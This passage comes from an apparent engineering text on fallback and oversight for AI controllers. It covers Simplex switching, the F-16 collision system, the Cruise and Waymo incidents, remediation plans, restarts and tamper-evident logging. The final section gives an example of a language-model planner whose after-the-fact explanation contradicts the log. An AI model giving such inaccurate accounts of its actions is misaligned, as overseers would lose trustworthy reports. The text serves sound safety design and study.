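Phan and colleagues note that in the original Simplex architecture, the AI controller stayed disabled until a person re-enabled it, an arrangement called latching. Latching suits a test flight, but a warehouse robot that latched after every close approach to a rack would spend much of its day waiting for someone to re-enable its AI controller.

The opposite extreme is to return control as soon as the switching rule allows. This causes chattering, because the AI controller's commands become recoverable again after only a few cycles of braking.

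Hysteresis prevents rapid switching between controllers by making the condition for return stricter than the condition for switching to the backup. At its top speed of 0.8 m/s, Phan's simulated rover switches to the backup if the next step would leave less than 0.41 m of free space. It returns control only with at least 0.81 m free, and covering the 0.4 m difference takes five cycles at full speed. Nesti's pendulum uses an index that is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the estimated recoverable region. The backup takes over at 1 and hands back control below 0.1. The exact gap between the two thresholds may matter little. Jäger and colleagues tried three values in simulation and found no consistent effect, because their backup already brought the robot well inside the recoverable region before returning control.

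A dwell time is the minimum period the backup must stay in control. With a dwell time of 5 s, the robot can switch to its backup at most 12 times a minute, however much a sensor flickers. The cause of the switch may still be present when the dwell time ends, so the system should also check the robot's state before the main controller takes over again.

The reason for the fallback should determine the method. If the robot only came too close to a rack and all its parts work, control can return automatically. After a sensor failure or an unexplained disagreement between channels, the fallback should latch. Nesti's rover uses both methods. Its speed caps end automatically, but after a full stop an operator has to acknowledge the event before the neural network can drive again.

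Automatic return can still leave the machine stuck. Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues (2021) warn in *Verification of Safety in Artificial Intelligence and Reinforcement Learning Systems* that the main controller and the fallback can work against each other and prevent progress. The warehouse robot might approach a blocked aisle, stop, switch back to its main controller and approach the aisle again, all night. A simple remedy is to latch the fallback on after, say, three activations in ten minutes.

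### Retraining the controller after a fallback

Phan's Neural Simplex is meant to prevent repeated fallbacks by retraining the neural network while the backup controller is in charge. During this time the network keeps generating commands, but the system does not carry them out. A simulation calculates what each command would have done, and a training program penalizes those that would have taken the system out of the recoverable region.

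Phan and colleagues ran their simulated rover 10,000 times through a field of obstacles. The backup took over in 456 runs, which gave about 71,000 training updates. They tested the network without the backup from 1,000 starting points, before and after these updates. The number of runs with an unrecoverable command fell from 100 to 8, and the number that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. Three million further steps of ordinary training helped less, probably because little of that training covered situations the network handled badly. However, the obstacles stood in the same places throughout, so the network may have partly memorized the layout.

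Retraining the network doesn't invalidate the safety argument, but each update resets the network's service record. A company could avoid resets during service by collecting the penalized commands and retraining the network later, under supervision.

### Backups that nobody has verified

A verified backup is hard to build for some machines. Fifteen aircraft flying toward the same point, for example, cannot simply brake. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) therefore bases its safety proof on the decision module instead of the backup.

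Like a predictive safety filter, the decision module simulates each command together with a backup plan and stores the last safe plan. In this design, however, even a neural network may generate the backup plan, and the module also switches to the stored plan if the simulation takes too long. The safety guarantee depends on a correct decision module and an accurate model of the machine, but not on the backup controller being correct.

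Mehmood and colleagues tested the method on simulated F-16s that started on a circle and flew toward the opposite side. Neural networks designed to keep two aircraft apart served as the backup. With three aircraft and no decision module, two passed within 175 feet of each other. With the module, which required 1,500 feet of separation, the closest pass was 1,602 feet. With four aircraft, the networks alone kept them at least 5,342 feet apart, while the module let them pass at 1,600 feet, so they stayed closer to their direct routes. Fifteen aircraft also crossed safely, with a closest pass of 1,500.5 feet. Real aircraft would need more than that half-foot margin, because wind and measurement errors easily exceed it.

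The simulation can include such errors. For seven robots with uncertain positions or disturbed movements, the module took about 2 ms to calculate all the places they might reach. The method becomes impractical for machines where this calculation takes longer than a control cycle, because the module would keep falling back on stored plans.

### Ground collision avoidance on the F-16

The F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System has used the same principle in service since 2014. Its main controller is a human pilot, whose behaviour is no easier to verify than a neural network's. The system predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If the path comes within a safety buffer of the ground, the system takes over and pulls up at 5 g. It returns control to the pilot as soon as the aircraft will clear the terrain.

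The system rescued the unconscious student pilot in May 2016, less than two years after it entered service. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, ordered him three times by radio to recover, and the system took over at about the third call. The instructor had noticed the problem in time but had no way to take control of the student's aircraft.

Hobbs and colleagues list the designers' priorities in order: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because pilots can switch the system off, and one pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots do so. The system therefore stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, at very low speed, and when a part it depends on has failed. This reduces nuisance activations but leaves the aircraft unprotected at those times. Pilots can also reduce nuisance activations during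 low flying by choosing a mode with smaller buffers.

The designers expressed "do not interfere" as a threshold for the time available, which they defined as the time left until the point where a pull-up would just scrape the ground. In a 1995 study, pilots dived toward the ground at various angles and speeds and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the designers concluded that an automatic pull-up with less than 1.5 s available would not bother an alert pilot, who would already have acted. In the 2016 dive, the aircraft was losing more than 900 feet a second, so it would have lost more than 1,350 feet in 1.5 s.

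A rescue proves that the system can work, but calculating a failure rate would also require a count of the dives in which it acted too late or not at all. Hobbs and colleagues mention a reliability of 98%, which reassured test pilots. If this means that the system fails in one dive out of 50, it would reach only SIL 1. That is still useful as a backup for a trained pilot, who is seldom on course to hit the ground. An AI controller that made dangerous errors more often would need a more reliable backup.

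The evidence also comes from an unusually favourable case, because the ground does not move and the system looks it up on a map instead of detecting it. A warehouse robot, by contrast, has to detect people who appear without warning.

ASTM F3269, an aviation standard, applies this kind of architecture to unmanned aircraft. According to Hobbs and colleagues, it requires rigorous verification of the backup, the monitor and the switching logic, so that a manufacturer can seek approval for a main controller that current certification methods cannot cover. Black-Box Simplex, by contrast, does not require the backup to be verified.

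The standard also describes aircraft with several backups, such as separate ones for avoiding the ground, other aircraft and forbidden airspace. Two backups may be needed at once and require opposite manoeuvres. For example, an aircraft may need to climb to avoid a hill but descend to avoid another aircraft. Researchers have not settled how best to choose between the backups. One approach combines them into a single system that searches for a manoeuvre that meets all their requirements.

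### When perception itself is wrong

Every rule so far uses the estimated state, so none would trigger a fallback for the chest-height pipe that the warehouse robot's scanner misses. The next state looks recoverable, the commands arrive on time and the readings are plausible. Only a second sensor with a different view would reveal the pipe.

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) tested such a second view on a simulated car. A neural network drove, and a separate program without machine learning searched the laser scanner's data for obstacles. This program is certain to detect an obstacle whose height is at least *kx* + *b*, where *x* is its distance and *k* and *b* depend on the scanner. With invented values of *k* = 0.01 and *b* = 0.1 m, it would detect a 40 cm box from 30 m away. The car in the earlier fog example could then drive at up to 52 km/h and still stop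 in time.

To imitate a missed obstacle, the researchers recorded the network's commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. The car hit an obstacle in its lane in all ten runs without protection, but stopped every time when the separate program was running.

However, because the car stopped for everything nearby, it finished only one run in ten when the obstacle was in the next lane. Bansal and colleagues then let the safety program use the neural network's estimate of the lane boundaries, so that the car braked for obstacles in its own lane but only eased off the accelerator for those beside it. With this change, the car finished seven runs in ten without a collision. In a different simulator, the safety program also sent the route planner the location of the missed obstacle, and the car completed 29 of 39 runs instead of stopping.

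Using the network's lane estimate weakens the separation between control and protection. Bansal and colleagues defend it by arguing that lane detection does not depend on obstacle detection, and that a car that misjudges its lane is unsafe anyway. But one network detects both lanes and obstacles from the same camera and scanner data, so low sun could make it miss a stopped lorry and shift the lane boundary at the same time. The safety program would then detect the lorry, place it in the next lane and only ease off the accelerator. Bansal and colleagues accept that the risk is higher than before when both outputs fail, and exclude this case from their guarantee.

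The guarantee also holds only if the sensors work and obstacles stand still or move away, so it does not cover a pedestrian who steps into the road or a scanner with a dirty lens.

When perception has failed, a backup controller that only brakes has an advantage over one that drives to the hard shoulder, because it needs no further information about the surroundings once it starts braking.

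## Remediation steps after a fallback begins

A robot that has braked to a stop is safe for the moment, but it blocks an aisle, its battery is running down, and nobody knows yet what went wrong. A remediation plan covers the time from the start of a fallback until the machine returns to service. It gives each step a starting condition, a time limit, a responsible person or device, and an alternative if the step fails.

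### A plan for the warehouse robot

Suppose dust on the warehouse robot's laser scanner cuts the distance at which it reliably detects people from 5 m to 2 m. At top speed the robot needs 3.7 m to stop for someone walking toward it, but at half speed (1 m/s) it needs only 1.9 m, so it can keep working at that speed for a short time. The time limits for people in this plan are invented.

| Step | Starts when | Time limit | Responsible | If it fails |
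|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce speed to 1 m/s | The scanner's range falls below 3.7 m | 0.75 s | Safety computer | Stop |
| Continue in degraded mode: deliver the current bin, then drive to the service bay | The robot has slowed to 1 m/s | 5 minutes | AI controller, under the safety computer's speed cap | Stop |
| Stop | An earlier step fails, or the range falls below 1.9 m | 0.75 s from 1 m/s | Backup controller | The safety computer cuts motor power and the spring brakes engage |
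| Secure the robot: brakes on, motor power off, warning light on | The wheels have stopped | 2 s | Safety computer | An alarm sounds and staff block the wheels |
| Call a person | The robot has stopped | Reply within 1 minute | Floor supervisor | The fleet software calls the next person on the list and closes the aisle to other robots |
| Diagnose | A technician arrives | 15 minutes | Technician | Staff release the brakes and push the robot to the workshop |
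| Restart | The technician has fixed the cause | 2-minute test at 0.5 m/s | Technician | The robot stops again and leaves service |

A more serious fault starts further down the table. If the scanner fails completely, the robot skips the first two steps and stops.

Each automatic alternative depends on fewer working parts than the one before it. Slow driving needs the scanner, the software and the motors, while the spring brakes work without power. The steps that people carry out also need alternatives, because the supervisor may be away.

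Degraded mode needs a time limit because staff in a busy warehouse will be tempted to keep using a robot that still delivers bins. If the remaining protection fails at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, the chance that it fails is about 1 in 120,000 during five minutes of slow driving and about 1 in 90 over a week of 16-hour days.

On a stationary machine, the first step reduces the agent's authority instead of speed. For the heated reactor, the gate could narrow the agent's setpoint range from 140–160 °C to 148–152 °C.

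### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

At about 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a traffic light in San Francisco. A pedestrian was crossing ahead of them against the signal. She cleared the Cruise car's lane but stopped in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) reconstructed the next few seconds from two reports that Cruise commissioned.

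| Time from the Cruise car's first contact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 s | She enters the Cruise car's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| −0.25 s | The Cruise car sends braking and steering commands |
| 0 s | It hits her at 18.6 mph, and its software classifies the impact as a side collision |
| 0.23 s | Its left front wheel runs over her |
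| 1.78 s | It stops |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over, dragging her |
| 3.8 s | The left front wheel spins because her body resists the car's movement |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect to the car |
| 5.8 s | The wheel slip triggers a degraded mode, which slows the car |
| 8.8 s | It stops for good, after dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph |

The car could have avoided the pedestrian if it had braked when she entered its lane. It had tracked both her and the Nissan but had not accounted for a possible collision between them.

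The car made its worst decision after it first stopped. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software chose its response to a collision based on the road users involved, the point of impact and the apparent severity. In many cases the car pulled over out of traffic, and in others it stayed where it was. This time it pulled over because the software wrongly detected a side collision. Pulling over was also unnecessary because the car was already in the outermost lane. The software didn't recognize this because of a map error, according to findings Cruise later published.

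A side camera showed the pedestrian's lower legs throughout, but the software did not recognize them as part of a person. The car stopped early only because a simple check on wheel slip detected that it was not moving normally. The check identified the wrong problem, but without it the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems on 2 November. It estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet driving four million miles a week, as Waymo's robotaxis did in early 2026, would have one every 2.5 to 25 weeks. Cruise's update changed how the software classified collisions, and with it the car would have remained stationary.

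Cruise's response also failed. Its remote staff could see and hear the collision within seconds, but Koopman found no sign that anyone working for Cruise called the emergency services. A bystander called them two minutes after the crash. Cruise first rated the crash as minor, and its crisis team did not establish until 3:45 the next morning that the car had dragged the pedestrian.

More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met officials later that day. Cruise planned to play the full video without explaining what it showed. In three meetings, connection problems probably prevented officials from seeing it properly, and Cruise's staff did not point out the dragging. The company's first two written reports to NHTSA, the American vehicle safety regulator, also left out the dragging. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

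The law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead, but Koopman advises readers to assume that the firm's report presents the company as favourably as possible. Whatever the intention, a remediation plan should name who calls the emergency services and who informs the regulator. The regulator should be told the worst known fact in words and not have to rely on a video, which can fail to play.

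### Would it be better always to stay still?

Pulling over is a reasonable response to a light side collision, but it was disastrous in the Cruise case because the car had misdiagnosed the collision. When a diagnosis is uncertain, it is better to choose a response that is acceptable under every plausible diagnosis. Staying still would have been acceptable whether the car had hit the pedestrian with its front or its side, but the car could pull over safely only if she was clear of it.

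The two possible mistakes also differ greatly in the harm they do. Suppose moving with someone trapped under the car does 1,000 times as much harm as blocking a lane while a person checks. The car should then move only if the chance that someone is trapped is below 1 in 1,000. It might be that certain after scraping a parked van, but it could not be after losing track of a pedestrian it had probably just hit.

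Koopman recommends that after any detected collision, the car wait briefly for remote assistance and locate every vulnerable person nearby, including anyone underneath it, before moving. In the Cruise crash on 2 October, the wait would have taken a few seconds, since the remote staff connected almost at once. They would probably have kept the car still, though Cruise first rated the crash as minor based on their description.

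A workable rule is for a car to stay still after any contact unless a specific, immediate danger makes staying worse, or a person has checked that nobody is under or against the car. The exception for danger is needed because a car on a level crossing has to get off the tracks even after a collision, and one beside a fire should move away.

That rule also depends on reaching a person quickly. A few cars waiting for help cause little trouble, but hundreds waiting at once can block a city's streets.

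### Remote staff and the San Francisco power cut

Robotaxi companies use remote assistance when a car cannot decide how to proceed. The car sends a question, a person answers it, and the driving software can accept or reject the advice. The staff usually don't steer or brake. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a typical one-way delay of 0.15 s for staff in the United States and 0.25 s for those abroad. In February 2026 about 70 people were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* reports that only a separate team in the United States, which handles crashes and other safety incidents, could move a stopped vehicle.

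On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to cross. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says a spike in confirmation requests caused delays that left some cars standing in the street. The company had introduced these confirmations as a precaution when it had far fewer cars.

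Waymo (2026) gave the figures in a filing to California's utilities commission, after first claiming that they were confidential. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its vehicles spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which the car could not proceed without help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. In the remaining cases, people had to retrieve the vehicle.

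City officials and news reports have described this as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which confuses stops with vehicles. The filing also says that some stops had ordinary causes, such as congestion. But the count leaves out every stop shorter than two minutes, and a stop just under that limit can hold up a lot of traffic in a junction.

At least three Waymo vehicles directly hindered emergency crews, according to SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters' way at two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut.

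A rough calculation shows why the staff fell behind. If each request takes 30 s to answer, Waymo's 70 staff can answer 140 requests a minute. If each of the 3,000 cars sends one request an hour, about 50 requests arrive a minute, and someone is nearly always free.

Now suppose 800 of the cars enter a blackout and request confirmation after every two minutes of driving. If no car had to queue, the fleet would send about 360 requests a minute. The staff cannot answer that many, so the queue grows until each car waits about five minutes per request. In reality, stalled cars also cause congestion, which other cars have trouble handling, so they send more requests.

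Removing the queue would take about 180 people. If the cars in the blackout asked for help only a tenth as often, the original 70 could cope easily. Reducing the number of requests therefore costs much less than keeping a large reserve of staff. The calculation for an ordinary day also treats requests as independent, but a blackout gives hundreds of cars the same reason to ask at the same time, just as a shared camera exposes a control system and a protective system to the same fault.

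The surge also affected the telephone line meant for police, firefighters and dispatchers. San Francisco's dispatchers called it 31 times, an emergency official told KTVU (*Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*). One of them spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). The event that stalled the cars had also overloaded the line, so the city could not use it to get them moved. A separate team should answer such calls. Since July 2026, California has required companies to answer them within 30 seconds.

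Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The timing supports this, since requests rose well above normal at about 5 pm but Waymo did not suspend its service until 5:55 pm. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send requests less often.

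These changes would help more in another blackout than in a different kind of emergency. An earthquake could damage roads, traffic lights and the mobile network at once, and raise questions that a blackout marker would not answer. Koopman argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake. Limiting the fleet would protect against a wider range of emergencies. If the wait for remote staff exceeded, say, one minute, the company would stop sending cars into the area and direct those already there to park while they still could.

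A lost connection needs its own plan. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that several companies design their vehicles to reach a minimal risk condition, usually by pulling over, if they cannot communicate with remote staff in time. This works for one car, but if the network fails across a city, hundreds of cars may need a place to pull over at the same time.

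Remote advice can also be wrong. American accident investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. Yet each of the seven companies that Markey's office questioned said its driving software would ignore dangerous advice. All seven refused to disclose how often their staff intervene, and without that figure outsiders cannot check whether a company has enough staff.

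### Emergency crews in 2026

Robotaxis kept obstructing emergency crews after the power cut. KQED reported that on 1 March 2026 a Waymo vehicle blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas. Texas tightened its rules in June after such incidents and now requires licences and emergency response plans, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026).

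In July NHTSA told the industry it had found a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency responders. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers* describes driverless vehicles that blocked ambulances and firefighters, drove into active emergency scenes, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke and traffic cones. The agency gave no count or rate, so its letter does not show whether the problem grew faster than the fleets. That month, a San Francisco supervisor called for fines on companies whose vehicles impede emergency crews (ABC7 San Francisco, *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response*, 2026).

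These incidents need different remedies. A car that has stopped in front of an ambulance needs a quick way for crews to move it. If a car drives past flares into a fire scene, it has not started a fallback, because its software has not recognized that anything is wrong. NHTSA called this inability a "functional insufficiency", according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). In ISO 21448, that term means a weakness in the design rather than a broken part.

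San Francisco's fire and emergency departments asked Waymo to connect their notices of areas to avoid directly to its software. This would cover both cases, and a car could then stay away from a fire it would not have recognized. Waymo's representative would not commit to this at the hearing in March.

### Returning an industrial plant to conventional or manual control

When an AI controller fails in an industrial plant, control should normally pass to a conventional controller, and to a person only if that controller also fails. Even the first transfer can disturb the process. Suppose the AI controller has a reactor's heating valve 55% open, but the conventional controller last held it at 30%. If the conventional controller starts from its old value, the valve will jump to 30%. To prevent this, engineers make the conventional controller track the valve's actual position while idle, so that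 it can start from 55% and adjust gradually.

An operator who takes over manually must first understand the plant's state and what the AI controller was doing. In the earlier example, a heating valve stuck fully open raises the reactor from 150 °C to its trip point of 170 °C in 200 s, so an operator who needs four minutes to work out the problem will be too late. Manual control can keep a plant running after an AI failure, but it cannot replace the trip.

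Operators who rely heavily on AI can also lose the manual skills they need when it fails, according to guidance that CISA and its partners published in December 2025. The guidance advises companies to train staff to check the AI's output against other sensors or their own senses, and to know what to do when the output is wrong.

Crews will not get enough practice from real failures. If the AI controller hands over control six times a year and six crews share the shifts, each crew has about a one in three chance of handling no takeovers in a given year. Each crew could run the plant by hand for one planned shift every three months and practise rare emergencies on a simulator.

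Under Section 4.1 of the guidance, on oversight, companies should list their AI components and everything that relies on them. They should also maintain a known good state, so that staff can tell when to restore the system from a backup. Operators should understand the conditions in which the AI gives unreliable results, and compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults.

The same section lists keeping operators trained as a benefit of involving them in decisions. This benefit is probably small if they only approve recommendations, since approving a setpoint gives little practice in choosing one.

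Under Section 4.2 of the guidance, AI systems should be able to fail without disrupting critical operations. Companies should update their existing safety and incident procedures to cover both attacks on the AI and the new ways it can fail, with instructions for bypassing or replacing it. Elsewhere, the guidance advises companies to agree with suppliers on when operators can switch off AI features themselves. This matters in an emergency because a bypass that needs the supplier's cloud service may fail along with the AI.

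The guidance is voluntary and sets no time limits for a takeover or conditions for a restart, so a company can follow it and still have no usable plan. Engineers have to specify for each plant how long the conventional controller may run alone, who may order manual control, and when the crew must shut the process down instead.

### Restarting

The Cruise car stopped and started moving again about a twentieth of a second later in one automatic sequence, so nobody had a chance to look under it. A person should restart the machine as a separate step, because moving it may still be unsafe after the fault signal ends.

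Suppose a worker kneels beside the warehouse robot and wipes the dust off its scanner. The scanner's range returns to 5 m, and the fault clears. If the robot restarts at that moment, it may run over the worker's hand.

Engineers separate the reset from the start, so that the reset only clears the fault and a second command starts the robot. The start button should be where the worker can see all around the robot without standing in its path. The software should respond when the worker releases the button, so that a jammed or taped-down button cannot start the robot. The robot also must not start when electrical power returns.

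These rules apply to latched fallbacks. Before restarting the robot after one, the technician should confirm that:

- the cause is known and fixed
- the scanner detects a test object 3.7 m away
- the brakes hold
- nobody is touching the robot or standing in its path
- the AI controller and the limits are the approved versions

Technicians often cannot reproduce a fault. If they find no cause, the robot should not return to full speed just because it works again. It could run at 1 m/s in an aisle closed to people until it has operated again under the conditions in which it failed.

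Restarting robots one at a time takes too long when a network failure stops a whole fleet. After a technician has repaired the network and someone has checked the aisles around the robots, a supervisor could restart them in groups, leaving out any robot with another fault.

A language-model agent that keeps its notes from before the failure may repeat the mistake that caused it after a restart. For example, an agent that wrongly noted that a temperature sensor reads 10 °C too high will raise the setpoint again. The agent should restart from an approved configuration and fresh plant readings, and an engineer should check its old notes before they are restored. On the heated reactor, the agent could first make recommendations without acting on them, then control the setpoint between 148 and 152 °C, and return to the full range only after operators have reviewed both stages.

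## What to log and how to protect the record

When a technician cannot reproduce a fault, the log may be the only evidence of what happened. The same applies to a collision involving a car with no driver, as SAE International's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021) points out. From the log, an investigator should be able to work out:

- what the sensors detected and how the AI controller interpreted it
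- what command the controller requested
- what command reached the actuators, and what the machine then did
- which limit, filter or person changed the command
- how much margin was left
- which versions of the controller and the limits were running

For driverless vehicles, SAE International's *Best Practice for Data Collection for Automated Driving System Dedicated Vehicles* recommends recording 39 data elements, meant to show what the system "saw" and "did". A machine with action limits also needs a record of each time the filter corrects the AI controller's command. Otherwise, braking ordered by the filter looks the same in the log as braking ordered by the controller.

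### A sample record

Suppose the warehouse robot is driving toward a doorway at 2 m/s when a roller door comes down 2.1 m ahead. The AI controller still classifies the doorway as open and requests an acceleration of +0.5 m/s². The safety filter replaces this with −1.6 m/s², as calculated earlier.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Record number and time | 1,482,906; 14:03:27.480 |
| AI controller's interpretation | Open doorway, from an image 0.08 s old |
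| Distance measured by the scanner | 2.10 m |
| Measured speed and acceleration | 2.00 m/s; 0.0 m/s² |
| Requested acceleration | +0.5 m/s² |
| Predicted distance when the command takes effect | 1.60 m |
| Margin left after full braking, *h* | 0.40 m |
| Acceleration sent to the motors | −1.6 m/s² |
| Reason for the change | Barrier filter, fixed-obstacle rule |
| Action by a person | None |
| Versions | Controller 4.2, filter 1.7, limits 12 |
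| Fingerprint of the previous record | 32 bytes |

The record needs both distances because the robot travels another 0.5 m before its brakes take hold. An investigator with only the measured 2.10 m would calculate that −1.1 m/s² was enough and wrongly conclude that the filter had braked too hard.

The measured acceleration is still zero for the same reason. At 50 records a second, the effect of this command appears about 13 records later. The log should therefore keep the command and the machine's response as separate fields. A difference between them may indicate worn brakes or a wet floor.

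The previous record shows why the robot was still at top speed, even though the filter normally starts to slow it 3.7 m from an obstacle. Just 0.02 s earlier, the scanner measured 9.14 m of free space because the door had not yet come down far enough to block its beam.

The log needs a separate code for missing readings. A failed scanner reading stored as 0 m would look like a collision, and repeating the last good reading would make the way look clear. UN rules on event data recorders, the crash recorders in ordinary cars, require a record of sensor failures, according to EUR-Lex.

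The version numbers have to identify the exact files, including the limits, because a working filter with the wrong braking figure can make the same decision as a faulty filter. The European Commission's rules on automated vehicles define a similar identifier for software relevant to a vehicle's approval.

The recorder should read the final command from the connection between the filter and the motor drives. If the AI controller's computer wrote the log, a crash or intrusion there could corrupt the log as well as the commands.

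### Continuous and event-triggered recording

At 200 bytes a record and 50 records a second, the robot produces 864 MB in 24 hours, or 315 GB a year, which fits on one ordinary drive. If four cameras each produce 30 images a second at 100 kB an image, they fill about 1 TB a day, roughly 1,200 times as much as the log records.

Engineers usually record numerical data continuously and keep images only around events. A memory buffer holds the last 7 s of images, or 84 MB, and overwrites the oldest as new ones arrive. When a trigger occurs, the recorder saves the buffer and the next 7 s. Twenty events a day need 3.4 GB of storage.

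Automated vehicles use a similar division. Under UN guidance summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*, the vehicle stores a time-stamped entry whenever the automated system switches on or off, leaves its operational design domain or starts a fallback. It also stores a detailed series of vehicle movements and sensor information around triggers such as collisions. According to TRL's *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, a British study, the time-stamped entries can establish whether the automated system was in control, and so who is legally liable, while the detailed series helps investigators reconstruct how the system responded.

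A trigger that is too sensitive fills the memory with ordinary events. In GlobalAutoRegs' *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), two industry associations argue that sudden deceleration is too sensitive a trigger for lorries and buses. They prefer to rely on detected collisions, with a second trigger as a supplement. But a collision trigger misses any contact that the software does not detect. The warehouse robot could therefore also save images at every fallback and whenever the filter changes a command by more than 1 m/s². The 2.1 m/s² change in the sample record would meet this condition.

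Some accidents have no single event that would trigger a recording. On Lion Air flight 610, the danger built up over many nose-down commands, each within its limit. An investigator can find such a pattern only in a continuous record.

The recorder should also keep running until the machine has been in its safe state for several seconds. In 2021 SAE International recommended recording 5 s before an event, and up to 0.25 s after a crash for impact and rollover sensors. It found no facts to suggest that a longer recording before the event would change any crash analysis. In the Cruise crash in San Francisco, the car hit a pedestrian and 1.83 s later began to pull over, dragging the pedestrian. A recording that ended 0.25 s after impact would have contained none of the dragging, and even a 7 s recording would have missed the last 1.8 s.

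### Keeping the clocks together

The robot's AI computer and safety computer each have their own clock. A cheap quartz clock that is off by 20 parts per million drifts 1.7 s a day. If the two clocks differ by even 0.3 s, an investigator could conclude that the AI controller ordered a stop before the filter intervened, when it actually ordered the stop afterwards.

Computers can correct this by exchanging messages. Suppose the safety computer sends a message when its own clock is at 0 ms, and the AI computer receives it at 305 ms on its clock. The AI computer replies at 400 ms on its clock, and the reply arrives at 105 ms on the safety computer's clock. With the four times in that order as *t*₁ to *t*₄, the AI computer's clock is ahead by

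((*t*₂ − *t*₁) − (*t*₄ − *t*₃))/2 = (305 + 295)/2 = 300 ms.

The calculation assumes that messages take equally long in both directions. If the reply took 10 ms longer than the first message, the result would be wrong by 5 ms, which is small enough for this robot.

The software should correct a running clock gradually and log each correction. Setting the clock back in one step could give two different moments the same timestamp. If each record has a higher number than the last, the numbers preserve the order of one computer's records even if its clock is wrong.

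### Surviving a loss of power

A crash can cut power to the recorder. If it holds records in memory and writes them to storage once a second, losing power destroys up to 50 of them, including those closest to the crash, which matter most.

A capacitor can supply enough energy to finish writing the log after a power loss. A recorder that draws 5 W for 2 s needs 10 J, which a 1.25-farad capacitor provides as it discharges from 5 V to 3 V. Recording images for the next 7 s takes more energy because the cameras also have to keep running. At 30 W in total, this takes 210 J, so the recorder needs a small battery.

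Each record should carry a checksum, a number calculated from its contents, so that software can detect whether the recorder only partly wrote the last record. Protecting records from fire is harder. In February 2026, a UN working group agreed on wording about power and communication failures but left fire-resistant storage unresolved, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Sending the most important records off the machine as soon as a trigger occurs can partly substitute for fire-resistant storage if the network still works.

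### Showing that nobody has changed the record

A company facing a lawsuit has a motive to alter its logs, and an intruder may want to hide an attack. A hash chain makes alterations easier to detect. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from data, and in practice any change to the data produces a different one. Each record's fingerprint also covers the fingerprint before it:

hash of record *n* = *H*(hash of record *n* − 1, contents of record *n*)

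If someone changes the requested acceleration in the sample record from +0.5 to −0.5, the record's hash no longer matches the copy in the next record. To hide the change, they must recalculate every later hash, but an ordinary computer can do this for a whole day's records in a few seconds. A chain stored only on the robot therefore gives little protection against anyone who controls the recorder.

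The robot can close most of this gap by sending its latest hash and record number to an outside server every minute, which takes less than 100 kB a day. Nobody can then change older records unnoticed without also changing the server's copy. The robot should also send a hash as soon as a trigger occurs, because people have the most reason to alter records from the last minute before a crash. The server should belong to someone with different interests, such as the warehouse's insurer. If the robot's maker runs the server too, the same employee may be able to change both the robot's records and the server's copy.

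| Measure | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Checksum on each record | Accidental damage | Deliberate changes |
| Hash chain on the machine | Changed, missing or reordered records | Changes by someone who recalculated the chain, or records cut from the end |
| Hashes on an outside server | Any change to records older than the last hash sent | What the original record contained |
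| Full copies on an outside server | What the original record contained | Events that the recorder missed |
| Signature with a key locked inside the recorder | Which recorder produced the record | Whether its inputs were correct |

None of these safeguards proves that a record was true when the recorder wrote it. If the scanner measures 9 m when the robot is right in front of a closed door, the robot produces a false record with a valid hash chain. Investigators can detect such errors only by comparing independent measurements, such as the scanner's distances and the distance the wheels have travelled.

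### Why a model's explanation is weaker evidence

If a supervisor asks the robot's language-model planner why the robot braked at the door, the planner might answer that it noticed the door was closed. The sample record contradicts this answer, because it shows that the AI controller requested more speed and the filter made the robot brake.

A language model generates an explanation in the same way as any other text, and the explanation may not match the calculation that produced the command. On robots with separate planning and action models, the planner may have no information about how the action model chose a movement. An explanation written after an accident can also draw on the outcome. Reasoning written before the action can't do that, but it may still leave out what determined the action.

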